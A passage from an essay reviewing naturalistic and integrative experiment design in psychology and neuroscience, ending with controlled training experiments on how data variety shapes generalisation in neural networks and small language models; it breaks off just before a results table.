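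Francis and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Most participants who pushed did so before the five people on the track began shouting for help. Experience with video games made no detectable difference. To test whether using a joystick made people more likely to push, the researchers had another 40 people answer written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard, and the two groups gave similar answers.

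In 2016 they suggested that seeing the victims makes the harm from doing nothing more vivid. Their robot-arm experiment is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because participants only read about the victims but still chose to sacrifice someone more often than readers called it acceptable. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews a later experiment that varied how visible the harm from inaction was and found that this made little difference. The same experiment compared pushing with only gesturing. In virtual reality, 53% of people pushed and 55% gestured, compared with 18% and 27% in the written versions.

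The gap between text and virtual reality seems fairly reliable for the footbridge dilemma, though its size varies. In another experiment in the review, it was only 43% against 31%. For dilemmas about which pedestrian a car should hit, one pair of studies found almost no difference between the two formats, so virtual reality doesn't have one general effect on moral choices. Francis and colleagues say they did not aim to predict real behaviour, which is sensible because their participants knew that nobody would die.

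### Eyes and heads that move

In a typical vision experiment, a person stares at a dot while pictures flash on a screen. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a brain response that peaks about 100 milliseconds after each picture appears. Outside the laboratory, our eyes jump from place to place, and we see clearly during the short pauses between jumps. Researchers have often treated the start of each pause as if it were a flash, because this is when a new image settles on the retina.

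Carvalho and Lampinen cite work by Amme and colleagues (2024) as evidence that visual processing changes in more natural viewing. *Investigating Saccade-Onset Locked EEG Signatures of Face Perception during Free-Viewing* used a similar approach with people looking around a virtual environment. In the three participants whose data the paper plots individually, the timing of the peak EEG response was tied to the start of each eye movement rather than its end. Had the response begun when the eyes landed, the peak should have come about 100 milliseconds after landing, regardless of how long the movement took. Researchers who time the response from the landing would therefore blur it by averaging peaks that don't line up.

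This is a useful warning about method, but it doesn't explain the timing. A flashed picture takes the viewer by surprise, whereas someone who moves their eyes has already glimpsed the target in peripheral vision, and their brain has sent a command to the eye muscles. Either the glimpse or the command could affect the response. Free viewing also produces very uneven data. One participant looked at the background 3,779 times, at bodies 747 times and at heads just 194 times. Brunswik would have wanted the data to reflect these natural frequencies, but they leave relatively few looks at heads for a study of face perception.

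*During natural vision, semantic novelty modulates fixation-related processing in primate cortex* used a neural network to estimate how much the meaning of what people saw changed from one fixation (a pause between eye movements) to the next. Across 3.4 million eye movements during full-length films, brain responses varied with the size of this change. The effect was stronger for films than for still images, but films also add movement and a story, so the two differ in more than realism.

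Restraining an animal can make two theories predict the same result. In *Toward a neuroscience of natural behavior*, Cisek and Green (2024) discuss the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps animals turn towards things. A monkey whose head is fixed in place can shift its gaze only by moving its eyes, so activity before the movement might be a command to move the eyes or a command to redirect gaze by any available means. The two theories make different predictions only when the head can turn as well. But freeing the head also changes the signals from the neck and the effort the movement takes, so a new pattern of activity still needs further tests.

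### How AI made free behaviour measurable

Brunswik had to interrupt a student during her day to ask her to judge sizes. Rosenberg and colleagues could record around 15,000 decisions per mouse in a single night without disturbing them, because software located the mice in the video. This approach is part of computational ethology, the use of computers to measure and analyse animals' natural behaviour.

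The first step is to track the body. Researchers used to attach markers to an animal or score videos by hand. Now a person marks points such as the nose and paws in a sample of video frames, and a neural network learns to find them in the rest. Rosenberg and colleagues filmed the maze from below in infrared light and used a program called DeepLabCut to track the nose, the middle of the body, the base of the tail and the four feet. Such programs tend to make mistakes when the body hides a paw, when two animals cross, or when the lighting differs from the training frames. Even perfect tracking would not show the animal's purpose, since a mouse that pauses at a junction could be choosing or resting.

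Researchers have to divide continuous movement into units. Some programs detect short recurring patterns, such as a turn or a rear, without anyone defining them in advance. The result depends on the typical unit length set in the program, so a mouse that slows, sniffs and turns might count as doing one thing or three. Jittery tracking can also look like a change in behaviour. Rosenberg and colleagues avoided most of these problems by reducing each mouse's path through their maze to a list of the junctions and dead ends it visited, although this left out what the rest of its body was doing.

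They could then test models of exploration on held-out data, as researchers do with slot-machine tasks. They fitted each model to 80% of a mouse's path and used it to predict the choices in the remaining 20%. At a junction with three options, guessing leaves 1.59 bits of uncertainty per choice. Their best models, which used roughly the last four locations, reduced this to 1.24 bits. This modest improvement is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the mouse's actual choice from 0.33 to 0.42.

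A much simpler model used just four numbers to describe tendencies such as going forward instead of turning back, and alternating left and right turns. Simulated mice with these tendencies searched the maze about 87% as efficiently as real mice, without any memory of where they had been. However, the model was worse at predicting individual choices, with about 18% more uncertainty than the best models.

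In studies of people, head-mounted cameras can record what is in front of the wearer during an ordinary day, and neural networks can label the objects in the footage. The camera shows where the head was pointing, so researchers also need an eye tracker to find out where the person was looking. The network may also miss objects that are blurred or partly out of view. Virtual reality avoids the labelling problem because the software already has the identity and position of every object. It can sort thousands of glances into background, bodies and heads, but the participants are looking at a designed environment instead of a natural one.

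Nedah Nemati, in *What is 'Natural' about Naturalistic Neuroscience?*, criticises the belief that automated tools for tracking behaviour give an objective view of it because they collect more data and remove the human observer. Researchers still decide which points to track and what counts as a pattern. The additional data may also be unsuited to the research question. A large arena may be good for studying how fear spreads through a group of rats, but it can make it harder to study how they use smell to communicate.

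### Naturalistic relative to what?

Nemati argues more broadly that researchers may use the label "naturalistic" for experiments with different aims, such as finding a brain circuit, learning how flexible an animal is, or comparing species. These aims require different kinds of control. She therefore thinks that no way of studying behaviour is privileged over all others, and that researchers should state their aims instead of relying on the label.

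Nemati's examples show why an animal's natural behaviour is hard to define. Rats have spread around the world with people and live in cities, so it isn't obvious which habitat should count as natural. Laboratories have bred "wild-type" fruit flies for generations, and one laboratory advises newcomers to try several common strains and choose the one that behaves most consistently. What seems natural also depends on the available technology. An experiment with a fly walking freely through a virtual landscape seems more natural than one with a fly whose head is fixed, but it will seem less natural once someone builds a better arena. Nemati adds that scientists know captivity changes animals largely because they first studied animals under controlled conditions.

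This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to have captured an animal's "true" behaviour. It is weaker against Carvalho and Lampinen, who call an experiment more naturalistic if it covers more of the natural variation over which *the theory* should hold. Their definition answers Nemati's question, "naturalistic relative to what?" A theory of how mice find water doesn't need to cover the steering-wheel task, but a theory of how mice learn in general has to cover both the wheel and the maze. To apply the definition, researchers still have to state what their theory is meant to cover, which many don't do.

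The labyrinth experiment refutes the claim that mice always need thousands of trials to learn where to go for a reward. But comparing it with laboratory tasks can't show whether the tunnels, the fixed location of the water or the freedom to explore made the difference, because all of them changed together. To find the cause, researchers have to change fewer things at a time, which is much the same reason Rust and Movshon gave for using artificial stimuli.

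Carvalho and Lampinen describe an experiment of this more modest kind by Anne Collins (2024). When people learn which button goes with each of two or three pictures, they could be updating the value of each button after every reward. Or they could be holding recent answers in working memory while slowly forming simple associations that don't involve value. Both accounts predict much the same choices here. Collins used the same basic task but increased the number of pictures to a handful. This put more strain on working memory, and the two accounts then made different predictions.

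## Experiments that vary the design itself

Collins could tell two theories apart by changing one feature of a familiar task, the number of pictures. Experimenters usually choose such features once and keep them fixed, along with the number of trials, the size of the payment and the wording of the instructions. In *The generalizability crisis* (2022), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni made much the same complaint as Brunswik about all of these choices. The usual margins of error account for how results might differ with other participants, but not for how they might differ with another sensible design.

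Take the claim that praise makes people work longer at a puzzle. Psychologists could test it in hundreds of sensible ways, with different puzzles, compliments and time limits. Suppose that the true effect averages 0.4 across these designs, with a standard deviation of 0.3. (The numbers are invented, and the unit is how much individual people differ in their response to praise.) If the effects follow a bell curve, 95% of designs have a true effect within 1.96 standard deviations of the average:

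0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.3, or about −0.19 to 0.99

The effect reverses in designs where it falls more than 1.33 standard deviations (0.4/0.3) below the average, so praise makes people give up sooner in about 9% of designs.

If a laboratory runs a single design with 10,000 people and measures an effect of 0.70 with a margin of error of 0.02, it will report that the effect lies between 0.68 and 0.72. That range is correct for this design, but the general effect of praise is only 0.4, and the other 0.3 is peculiar to the design. The laboratory can't detect the mistake from its data, because the results would look the same if the general effect were 0.7 and the design added nothing. Testing more people would measure the total more precisely, but the laboratory needs other designs to separate the two parts.

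Joachim Vandekerckhove gives the formula in a commentary on Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*:

error variance = σ²/P + τ²/k

Here σ is the spread across people, P is the total number of participants, τ is the spread across designs and k is the number of designs. In the praise example σ is 1 and τ is 0.3. Taking square roots gives the typical error in the estimate of the general effect:

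| Participants | Designs | Part due to people | Part due to designs | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A hundred people spread over 25 designs, four to each, give a better estimate of the average effect across designs than 10,000 people in one design. Testing more designs makes that estimate more precise, but it doesn't reduce how much the effect varies between designs, so the true effect in a new design still probably lies between −0.19 and 0.99. To narrow that range, researchers have to find out which features of a design change the effect.

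All of this assumes that someone can list the possible designs and draw from them at random. Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, reply that nobody can define the full set of ways to turn an abstract concept such as praise into a procedure. Donkin and colleagues (2021), in *Observing effects in various contexts won’t give us general psychological theories*, object that generalisation comes from theories that explain what many observations have in common, not from collecting more observations. They add that past behaviour is an especially poor guide in psychology, because people act differently once they know something new. These are good reasons not to treat the figure of 0.4 as a discovery about the mind, but the margin of error reported by the laboratory with 10,000 participants is still far too small for its claim.

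### How far results move when the task changes

Only experiments can settle how large the spread across designs is. Eckstein and colleagues, whose three learning tasks gave such different learning rates, found the problem by accident. They had meant to combine the tasks into a fuller picture of how learning develops in adolescence. Each task showed a clear pattern with age, but the patterns contradicted one another. Published studies also disagree. Learning rates rise with age in some, fall in others, and in others peak or dip in the teenage years or don't change at all. Differences between laboratories or participants could explain the disagreement among published studies, but not the one among these three tasks, because the same people did all three in one session.

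The butterfly task shared more features with each of the other two tasks than those two shared with each other. Once the researchers set aside differences in average level and spread, people's parameters in one task predicted their parameters in another mainly when the tasks were similar. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule, but if similarity between tasks can be measured, researchers might be able to predict how far a finding will generalize.

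*Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* also reports partial carry-over. Participants did a go/no-go task, in which they learned when to press a button and when to hold back, and a switching task, in which the better option changed. People whose choices depended strongly on good outcomes in one task tended to show the same pattern in the other (correlation 0.47). Those people were, if anything, less sensitive to bad outcomes in the switching task (correlation −0.3).

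Psychologists measure working memory with both the N-back task, in which people watch a stream of items and say whether each one matches the item a few steps earlier, and the OSPAN task, in which they memorise items while doing sums. *Credibility revolution* cites several studies in which scores on the two tasks were only weakly correlated, often too weakly to be statistically significant. A finding about working memory based on one task may therefore not hold for the other.

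One study used a cue on the screen to tell people whether to respond quickly or accurately. The cue seemed to work even when another image, called a mask, hid it from conscious view. As Almaatouq and colleagues recount, Baribault and colleagues (2018) repeated the study in nearly 5,000 tiny experiments, randomly varying 16 features that should not have mattered, such as the cue's colour. The cue changed behaviour only in the versions where people could consciously see it. A single failed replication could have been blamed on the wrong choice of colour or mask, but varying so many features left little room for that argument.

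Another way to vary the design is to have different people choose it. In a project by Landy and colleagues (2020), 15 research teams each designed their own study of the same hypothesis. This keeps the result from depending on one team's habits and shows directly how much results vary across designs. It is less suited to explaining that variation, because 15 studies may differ in far more than 15 ways. Meta-analysis, which pools published studies, has the same problem on a larger scale. One meta-analysis of "nudges", small changes to how a choice is presented, covered more than 400 studies. Critics said it mixed studies too different to pool, and there was no common scale for measuring how different they were.

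### Mapping the possible experiments

Almaatouq and colleagues propose to construct that scale before collecting the data. Their method, integrative experiment design, begins with a design space, the set of all experiments that could be run on a question, with one dimension for each choice the experimenter makes. Their example is whether groups do better than the same number of people working alone. A century of research has given conflicting answers. The dimensions would cover the task (whether it can be divided up, whether it has one right answer), the members (how skilled and varied they are) and the way they work together (how many there are, who can talk to whom). The researchers think there could be more than 50 dimensions. Every past or future experiment then has coordinates, which show how it differs from any other.

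Next, the researchers pick points in the space. They usually can't test every point, because the number of possible experiments grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Eight yes-or-no dimensions give 256 experiments, which a large project could manage, but 20 give over a million. So they draw a random sample, spread their points evenly, or run a few experiments and use a statistical model to choose the most informative ones to run next.

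They then fit a model to the results and use it to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. This is held-out testing, as with the slot machines, except that the researchers hold out whole designs instead of a person's later choices. They use the failed predictions to work out what to revise. If two experiments with the same coordinates give different results, the map lacks a dimension. If experiments that are far apart keep giving the same result, some of the dimensions are irrelevant and can be removed. If no model predicts new experiments at all, this kind of behaviour may not allow general theories.

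In 2020, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths revised a cognitive model using a method called *scientific regret minimization*. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website where more than 4 million people made 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should spare. An algorithm drew the dilemmas from a nine-dimensional space of over 9 million. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the choices and used it to find where a simpler cognitive model went wrong. They then improved the simpler model and tested its new predictions in further experiments. The final version had more than 100 meaningful predictors, far more than psychologists are used to, but each could still be inspected.

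Such projects are expensive, but Almaatouq and colleagues argue that running many small experiments costs more. By their rough estimate, a typical paper costs $100,000 in labour and only $1,000 in data, so a field that explores 100 points over a few decades can spend tens of millions of dollars. One integrative experiment could explore the same points for $2 million, even if it needed ten times as much data as the whole field had collected and ten times the labour of an ordinary paper. The comparison slightly favours the integrative experiment, because it depends on a list of dimensions that the decades of small experiments supplied.

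### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Many people would turn down a coin toss that wins them $150 or loses them $100, even though it is worth $25 on average. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains this by loss aversion, the tendency to count a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If losses count double, the toss feels like 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200, which is −25. The theory also holds that people give small probabilities too much weight, which could be why they buy lottery tickets.

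Researchers had tested such theories on modest sets of gambles. Even a series of prediction competitions designed to be broad used little more than 100 pairs of gambles, which an algorithm drew from a 12-dimensional space. Peterson and colleagues (2021, described in Almaatouq and colleagues) collected choices for over 10,000 pairs, which was enough data to use neural networks without the networks simply memorising the answers.

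Peterson and colleagues first used machine learning to find the strongest version of each old theory. Prospect theory, for example, limits how people might transform money and probabilities but doesn't fix the exact curves, so the team searched for the curves that predicted choices best. This ensured that no theory would do worse because of a poorly chosen formula. More flexible models still predicted better, so people's choices had some regularity that even the best version of prospect theory didn't capture.

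A flexible network is hard to interpret, so the regularity it found still had to be put in a form people could understand. Peterson and colleagues found that they could keep the form of prospect theory if they let the strength of loss aversion and of probability weighting vary smoothly from one choice problem to another. As an illustration, if losses in the coin toss counted 1.2 times as much as gains instead of twice as much, the toss would feel like 75 − 60, or +15, and people should accept it. Traditional prospect theory treats the multiplier as a fact about people, but in the revised theory it also depends on the problem, for example on how widely the outcomes vary and whether all of them are losses.

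This is an improvement over studying 100 pairs of gambles, and it explains how Kahneman and Tversky could be right about the problems they studied without being right about all of them. But the part of the theory that describes the dependence on context is complicated, and harder to grasp than "losses loom larger than gains". The study's ten thousand pairs of gambles also all belong to one task, in which people read a list of outcomes and probabilities. Somebody deciding whether to change jobs has no such list.

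### When punishment helps a group

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied the rules of a public goods game as well as the numbers in it. In this game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among all the players. The group does best when everyone contributes, but each player does better by holding back. For example, suppose four players have 20 coins each and the multiplier is 1.6. If everyone puts in everything, the pot grows from 80 coins to 128 and each player ends with 32. If one player keeps her coins, the pot grows from 60 to 96, so the other three end with 24 each and she ends with 44.

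In some versions players can pay to take coins away from others, and for 25 years researchers have argued about whether this helps. Punishment frightens free-riders into contributing. It also destroys money, because a player who pays one coin to take three from someone else leaves the group four coins poorer.

Alsobay and colleagues described the game with 14 parameters. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played 1 to 30 rounds. Other parameters set whether players could chat, see one another's earnings or reward one another, and whether their coins started in their own account (opt-in) or in the pot (opt-out). In the first wave, they spread 320 conditions evenly over this space, in 160 pairs. The two games in each pair differed only in whether they allowed punishment. To cover more conditions, they ran nearly every game only once. In the second wave, they drew 20 new pairs at random, preregistered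 them, and ran each version 8 to 12 times. In all, 7,100 people made 147,618 decisions.

The table gives averages first without punishment, then with it. An efficiency of 0 means the group earned what it would have if nobody had contributed, and 1 means it earned what it would have if everyone had contributed fully.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Share of coins contributed | 73% → 80% | 74% → 82% |
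| Efficiency, all designs | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| Efficiency where punishment did most harm | 0.78 → 0.44 | 0.72 → 0.40 |
| Efficiency where it did most good | 0.56 → 0.80 | 0.63 → 0.81 |

Punishment reliably makes people contribute more, but on average it leaves them slightly poorer, although the average loss in the second wave fell just short of statistical significance. The abstract gives the range of effects as a 44% reduction to a 43% improvement. The 43% figure comes from the first wave, where the researchers had to group similar designs because they had run each one only once. In the more careful second wave, the largest improvement was 29%. Even that range is probably too wide, since chance tends to exaggerate the highest and lowest of 20 noisy estimates. The researchers estimate that real differences between designs account for a little over a third of the variation in the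 second wave, which is still enough that whether punishment works depends on the design.

The researchers fitted several models to the first wave and tested how well they predicted the second. The best was a fairly simple regression that included interactions between pairs of parameters. Measured against a baseline of always guessing the first wave's average, it accounted for 53% of the variation in how the new games with punishment turned out. The researchers gave the same problem to 53 academics and 500 laypeople. The academics' average forecast accounted for 2% of the variation and the laypeople's for 5%, and none of the 553 beat the model. The model had been fitted to 160 earlier comparisons, an advantage the forecasters presumably lacked, and with only 20 test designs its margin over the experts is uncertain. Still, the experts' failure to do better than the public is striking. They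 knew from decades of separate studies which factors mattered, but this did not help them predict the combined effects of several factors.

Communication mattered most. Shuffling the information about which games had a chat window raised the model's error by 60%, compared with 18% for whether the game was opt-in or opt-out and 11.5% for the number of rounds. The effects of some design features depended on others. Longer games made punishment more useful only if players could talk. Starting the coins in the pot helped when players could withdraw any amount, but hurt when they had to leave all or nothing. An experimenter who varied the number of rounds in a game without chat would have concluded, correctly for that game, that more rounds didn't help.

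Many earlier studies had varied the strength of the punishment relative to its cost, but this ratio made almost no difference to the predictions. Alsobay and colleagues admit that the model may have fitted quirks of the first wave here instead of a general pattern.

*Science* published the study in April 2026, and MIT Sloan (2026), where some of the researchers work, called it the first empirical demonstration of integrative experiment design. The study covered only one population, online workers, and earlier research had found that punishment works differently in different societies. Its regression also predicts what happens to a group's earnings without describing what any player thinks. Players may use the chat to agree on what counts as fair, or to stop two people punishing the same offender, but the experiment doesn't show which.

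### The dispute over the method

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the proposal with 31 commentaries, many of which criticised the map. If its dimensions come from past studies, they inherit the blind spots of the researchers who ran those studies. In *Explore your experimental designs and theories before you exploit them!*, Dubova, Sloman and colleagues (2024) worry that researchers will settle too early on existing tasks and stop inventing new ones. Others pointed out that the list of dimensions may be endless, or that two laboratories may use the same name for different things. For example, a dimension called "working memory" would mean little if one laboratory measured it with the N-back and another with the OSPAN.

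Almaatouq and colleagues reply that the map doesn't have to be right at the start, because contradictory results will show where a dimension is missing. They add, fairly, that ordinary experiments have all the same problems, which go unstated. But contradictory results can reveal a missing dimension only if it varies from one run to the next. If every laboratory recruits online workers and shows them the task on a screen, no contradiction between their results can reveal that the screen matters.

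Some critics would rather start with theory. Hoffman, Quillien and Burum (2024), in *The social sciences needs more than integrative experimental designs*, welcome the method but say that the lack of adequate theories is just as serious a problem. They want theories that are "well-specified" and "grounded", meaning that the processes they invoke should be well understood. Vandekerckhove, who worked on the experiment with the hidden cues, gives an example from medicine. Washing hands between patients may seem pointless to someone who has never heard of germ theory, yet it can distort the results of an experiment that doesn't control for it. Researchers therefore need some theory before they can map the space of possible experiments.

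Here the two sides do want different things. Almaatouq and colleagues accept theories from any source, including a machine-learning model, and judge them mainly by how well they predict new experiments. When an accurate account of the world conflicts with one that gives people a feeling of understanding, they choose the accurate one. That is reasonable for an official deciding whether to allow punishment. A cognitive scientist has more reason to hesitate, because a theory can predict behaviour accurately without identifying the mental process that produced it.

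Kellen and colleagues argue that there is not much of a problem to solve. They say that research on human memory did accumulate through ordinary experiments, and that inconsistent results elsewhere may only mean that a study had hidden preconditions or that two groups were studying different things. Simon's law of memory span, which combined numbers from separate experiments, supports their case. Almaatouq and colleagues concede that memory research is among the clearest successes, but attribute this to the field's reliance on shared tasks. They also quote a review, which Kellen and colleagues had themselves cited, according to which it is "currently unrealistic" to expect one theory to explain all the findings on short-term memory. And they argue that the old approach fails to uncover the very preconditions that Kellen and colleagues describe.

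The objection most relevant to natural behaviour comes from Brunswik's modern followers. In *Representative design*, Holleman, Dhami and colleagues (2024) argue that psychology has had a realistic alternative for seventy years and that integrative design cannot guarantee that its results hold outside the laboratory. A method that spreads its points evenly gives a rare situation as much weight as a common one, which was Brunswik's complaint about factorial designs. For instance, the average loss from punishment in the first wave would match the average in real groups only if those groups were spread over the mathematical space in the same way as the experiment's points, and nobody supposes that they are.

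Almaatouq and colleagues agree that researchers who want to generalise to people's present surroundings should sample from them, but they give two reasons for studying other situations too. Surroundings change, and a 2006 experiment with an online music market resembles ordinary life more closely now than it did then. Some situations are also worth studying before they exist, such as the rules of a social network that nobody has built yet. The two methods are easier to combine than the exchange suggests. Evenly spread experiments can show how an effect depends on the situation, and a survey in Brunswik's style can show how often each situation occurs, so researchers can weight the results accordingly. Combining them requires both a good map and a good survey, though, and neither exists for most questions in psychology.

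## Training experiments on how data shape generalisation in AI systems

The people in these experiments had a lifetime of experience that the experimenters did not control. To find out how experience affects what people can generalise to, psychologists would have to raise identical children in environments that differed in only one respect. They can do something like this with rats, and Carvalho and Lampinen cite evidence that rats explore more and learn new tasks better if they grow up with company, toys or extra space. Neural networks allow a much cleaner experiment, because researchers can train the same network twice, changing only one feature of the training data, and test both copies on problems that were in neither training set.

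### Learning by acting

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made this point in 1988 and doubted that neural networks would recombine what they know so systematically. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, tried to find out when networks do this.

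Researchers trained two versions of a network, identical except for the final layer, to follow instructions such as "find a red ball" in a small simulated room with two objects. They kept some combinations of colour and shape for the test. One version, an agent, moved around the room and earned a reward for bumping into the right object. The other, a classifier, saw only the opening view as a still image and had to answer "left" or "right". On the new combinations, the agent was right 100% of the time and the classifier 80%, averaged over five training runs of each.

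The agent and the classifier differed in more than one way. The agent learned from rewards and the classifier from correct answers, and only the agent could walk up to the objects during the test. The classifier got only 95% right even on instructions it had trained on, perhaps because distant objects are hard to tell apart. Some of the 20-point gap may therefore come from the agent's better view rather than better learning.

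In a more informative comparison, the same researchers trained agents to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, then tested whether they could put the other seven there. Agents in a three-dimensional room succeeded 63% of the time, and agents in a flat grid seen from above succeeded 40% of the time. When the grid scrolled to keep the agent at the centre of its view, the success rate rose to 60%. Most of the 3D room's advantage thus came from the agent's viewpoint. The comparison of the mouse labyrinth with the steering wheel could not isolate a cause in this way.

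The variety of the training data also mattered. Hill and colleagues taught agents to follow instructions like "find something that is not a box", then tested them on objects they had never practised negating. After practice with 6 objects, agents got 40% right, which is worse than guessing. With 40 objects they got 60%, and with 100 they got 78%. The researchers suspect that the six-object agents had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five objects. Someone who had run only the six-object version might have concluded that such networks can't learn negation.

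It isn't clear how far the benefit of acting extends. Lampinen, who worked on the study, wrote years later in *What cognitive science can learn from AI* that he was disappointed to have seen little controlled evidence that experience of a world improves language models' performance on language-only tests.

### When a network stops memorising

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) isolated variety more completely in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a problem for which they could calculate the best possible answers. The network is given a few pairs of inputs and outputs, infers the rule that connects them, and predicts the next output. Doing this without any change to its internal numbers is known as in-context learning. In the simplest case the rule is y = wx plus random noise, and w is the number to find. In the main experiment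 each rule had eight such numbers and the network was given up to 16 examples. The researchers varied the number of different rules in training from a handful to about a million, while keeping the total amount of training the same.

A network could succeed in training by memorising. It would assume that any new rule is one of the training rules, and average those rules according to how well each fits the examples. Or it could use ridge regression, a general method that works for any rule:

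w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Here Σ means "add up over the examples" and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. When there are few examples, σ² pulls the estimate towards zero. Suppose, as an invented example, that the training data contained only the rules w = 1 and w = 3, the new rule is w = 1.8, and every example has x = 1 and y = 1.8.

| Examples seen | Memoriser's estimate of w | Ridge estimate of w |
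|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.77 |

More evidence makes the memoriser worse, because it becomes certain that the rule is the nearest one it knows.

With up to about 64 training rules, the real network behaved like the memoriser, doing very well on the training rules and badly on new ones. As the number of rules grew, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, more training on the same rules generally pushed the network towards memorising. Above that threshold, it pushed the network towards ridge regression, even though memorising would still have scored better on the training rules.

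The threshold depends on the network, and for a smaller network it was between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many tasks a person needs. Raventós and colleagues also acknowledge that no one knows how to count the "tasks" in a body of text. But the experiment shows that a failure to generalise can come from the data. If a psychologist trains a network on one paradigm and it only memorises, that is weak evidence about what the same network would do after more varied training.

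### A phrase the models never saw

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days", even though "a" normally goes with a single thing. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found only 2,448 examples of this construction in a collection of 100 million words, or about one in every 5,000 utterances. They trained small language models on the full collection and on a version without these examples.

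To get a test item right, a model had to give the correct phrase a better score than each of four incorrect versions, such as "a five beautiful days" or "beautiful five days". Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models that had seen the phrase scored about 70%, compared with 47% for models that had not. Simple programs that only count short sequences of words scored zero.

In another version of the data, Misra and Mahowald replaced the phrase with a scrambled order, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this version scored 37% on the scrambled order and about 43% on the real one, even though they had only seen the scrambled order. Something else in English must support the real order, so the researchers removed other sentences to find it. Models trained without phrases like "a few days" and "six months is a long time", in which a plural amount behaves like a single thing,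 gave the missing phrase a lower probability. Randomly removing as much text as in their largest cut did less harm. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look more similar to the missing phrase, made almost no difference.

A cruder statistic also helped, namely that adjectives are nearly 15 times as common as numbers after "a" or "an". Evening out that ratio had one of the largest effects. Models that saw half of the original examples generalised better if that half contained many different adjectives and nouns, just as variety helped Hill's agents.

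This method depends on the researcher guessing which sentences matter. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead selected them with an influence function, which estimates how much a model's preferences would change if one training sentence counted for slightly more. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern itself, then retrained the model. Accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that mattered for a different pattern typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. The largest drops were generally on patterns the models had barely learned, so the median may exaggerate how much models depend on indirect evidence for patterns they have learned well.

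In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked influence functions against sentences they knew a model had relied on. The sentences the method picked out were relevant on average, but often didn't contain the property in question. This problem affects Dai and colleagues' findings less, because they confirmed their selection by retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues also describe a study by Oba and colleagues with the opposite result. Models learned to use invented words from direct examples added to the training text, but not from indirect ones.

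Models can also learn the form of a phrase without learning its meaning. "He can't walk, let alone run" makes sense because running is harder than walking. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) reports that models trained on a human-scale amount of text had some grasp of where "let alone" can go in a sentence, but scored 4.9% on a test of its meaning, where a model that understood it should have scored nearly 100%. According to *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026), earlier studies of other rare phrases found a similar gap between form and meaning in many small models.

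### What a child could learn from sentences alone

These experiments matter for an old argument that much of language must be innate. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that some very simple families of languages cannot be learned from example sentences alone. One such family consists of languages in which people can say "good", "very good", "very very good" and so on. There is one language for each maximum number of verys, and one with no maximum. A child who has heard up to three verys in a row might guess that three is the limit, and raise her guess if she hears four. But if there is no limit, she will go on raising it for ever. If she instead decides that there is no limit, the real limit could still be the most she has heard, and then no further sentence will correct her.

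In his theorem, Gold assumed that the learner hears only grammatical sentences, in any order, and must end up with exactly the right language, whichever one it is. A learner who is also told which sentences are ungrammatical can succeed. Carvalho and Lampinen count the theorem among the sources of the view that children are born with the precursors of language.

Language models don't refute Gold's proof, because they learn under conditions that break its assumptions. They learn from ordinary text, where the absence of a fourth "very" from a million sentences is evidence, and they produce probabilities instead of settling on one exact grammar. Few training experiments have looked at how models use such absences. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) points out that most of these experiments, which linguists call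 "controlled rearing", study what helps a model extend a pattern and not what stops it from extending the pattern too far. Even within Gold's assumptions, a child can succeed if she considers only some of the languages in the family. The proof doesn't require this restriction to be specific to language.

The stronger case for innateness is the "poverty of the stimulus", Noam Chomsky's argument that children master rules for which they hear hardly any direct evidence. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, English speakers move "will" to the front, although "did" comes earlier in the sentence. By one count, sentences that could teach a child this make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children.

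Most language models are little use for testing the poverty of the stimulus argument because they train on billions of words, whereas estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from 6 million to 60 million. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models on 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three-quarters of them transcribed speech. They removed the sentences they counted as direct evidence for the grammatical rules being tested, then checked whether the models gave the correct sentence in a pair a higher probability.

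Besides questions, the tests covered reflexives, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself" (not "himself"). They also covered islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word can't be moved out of ("Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is wrong), and when "want to" can be shortened to "wanna" ("Who do you wanna laugh?" is wrong). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A model that guessed would score 50. The word counter is a program that only tallies sequences of up to five words.

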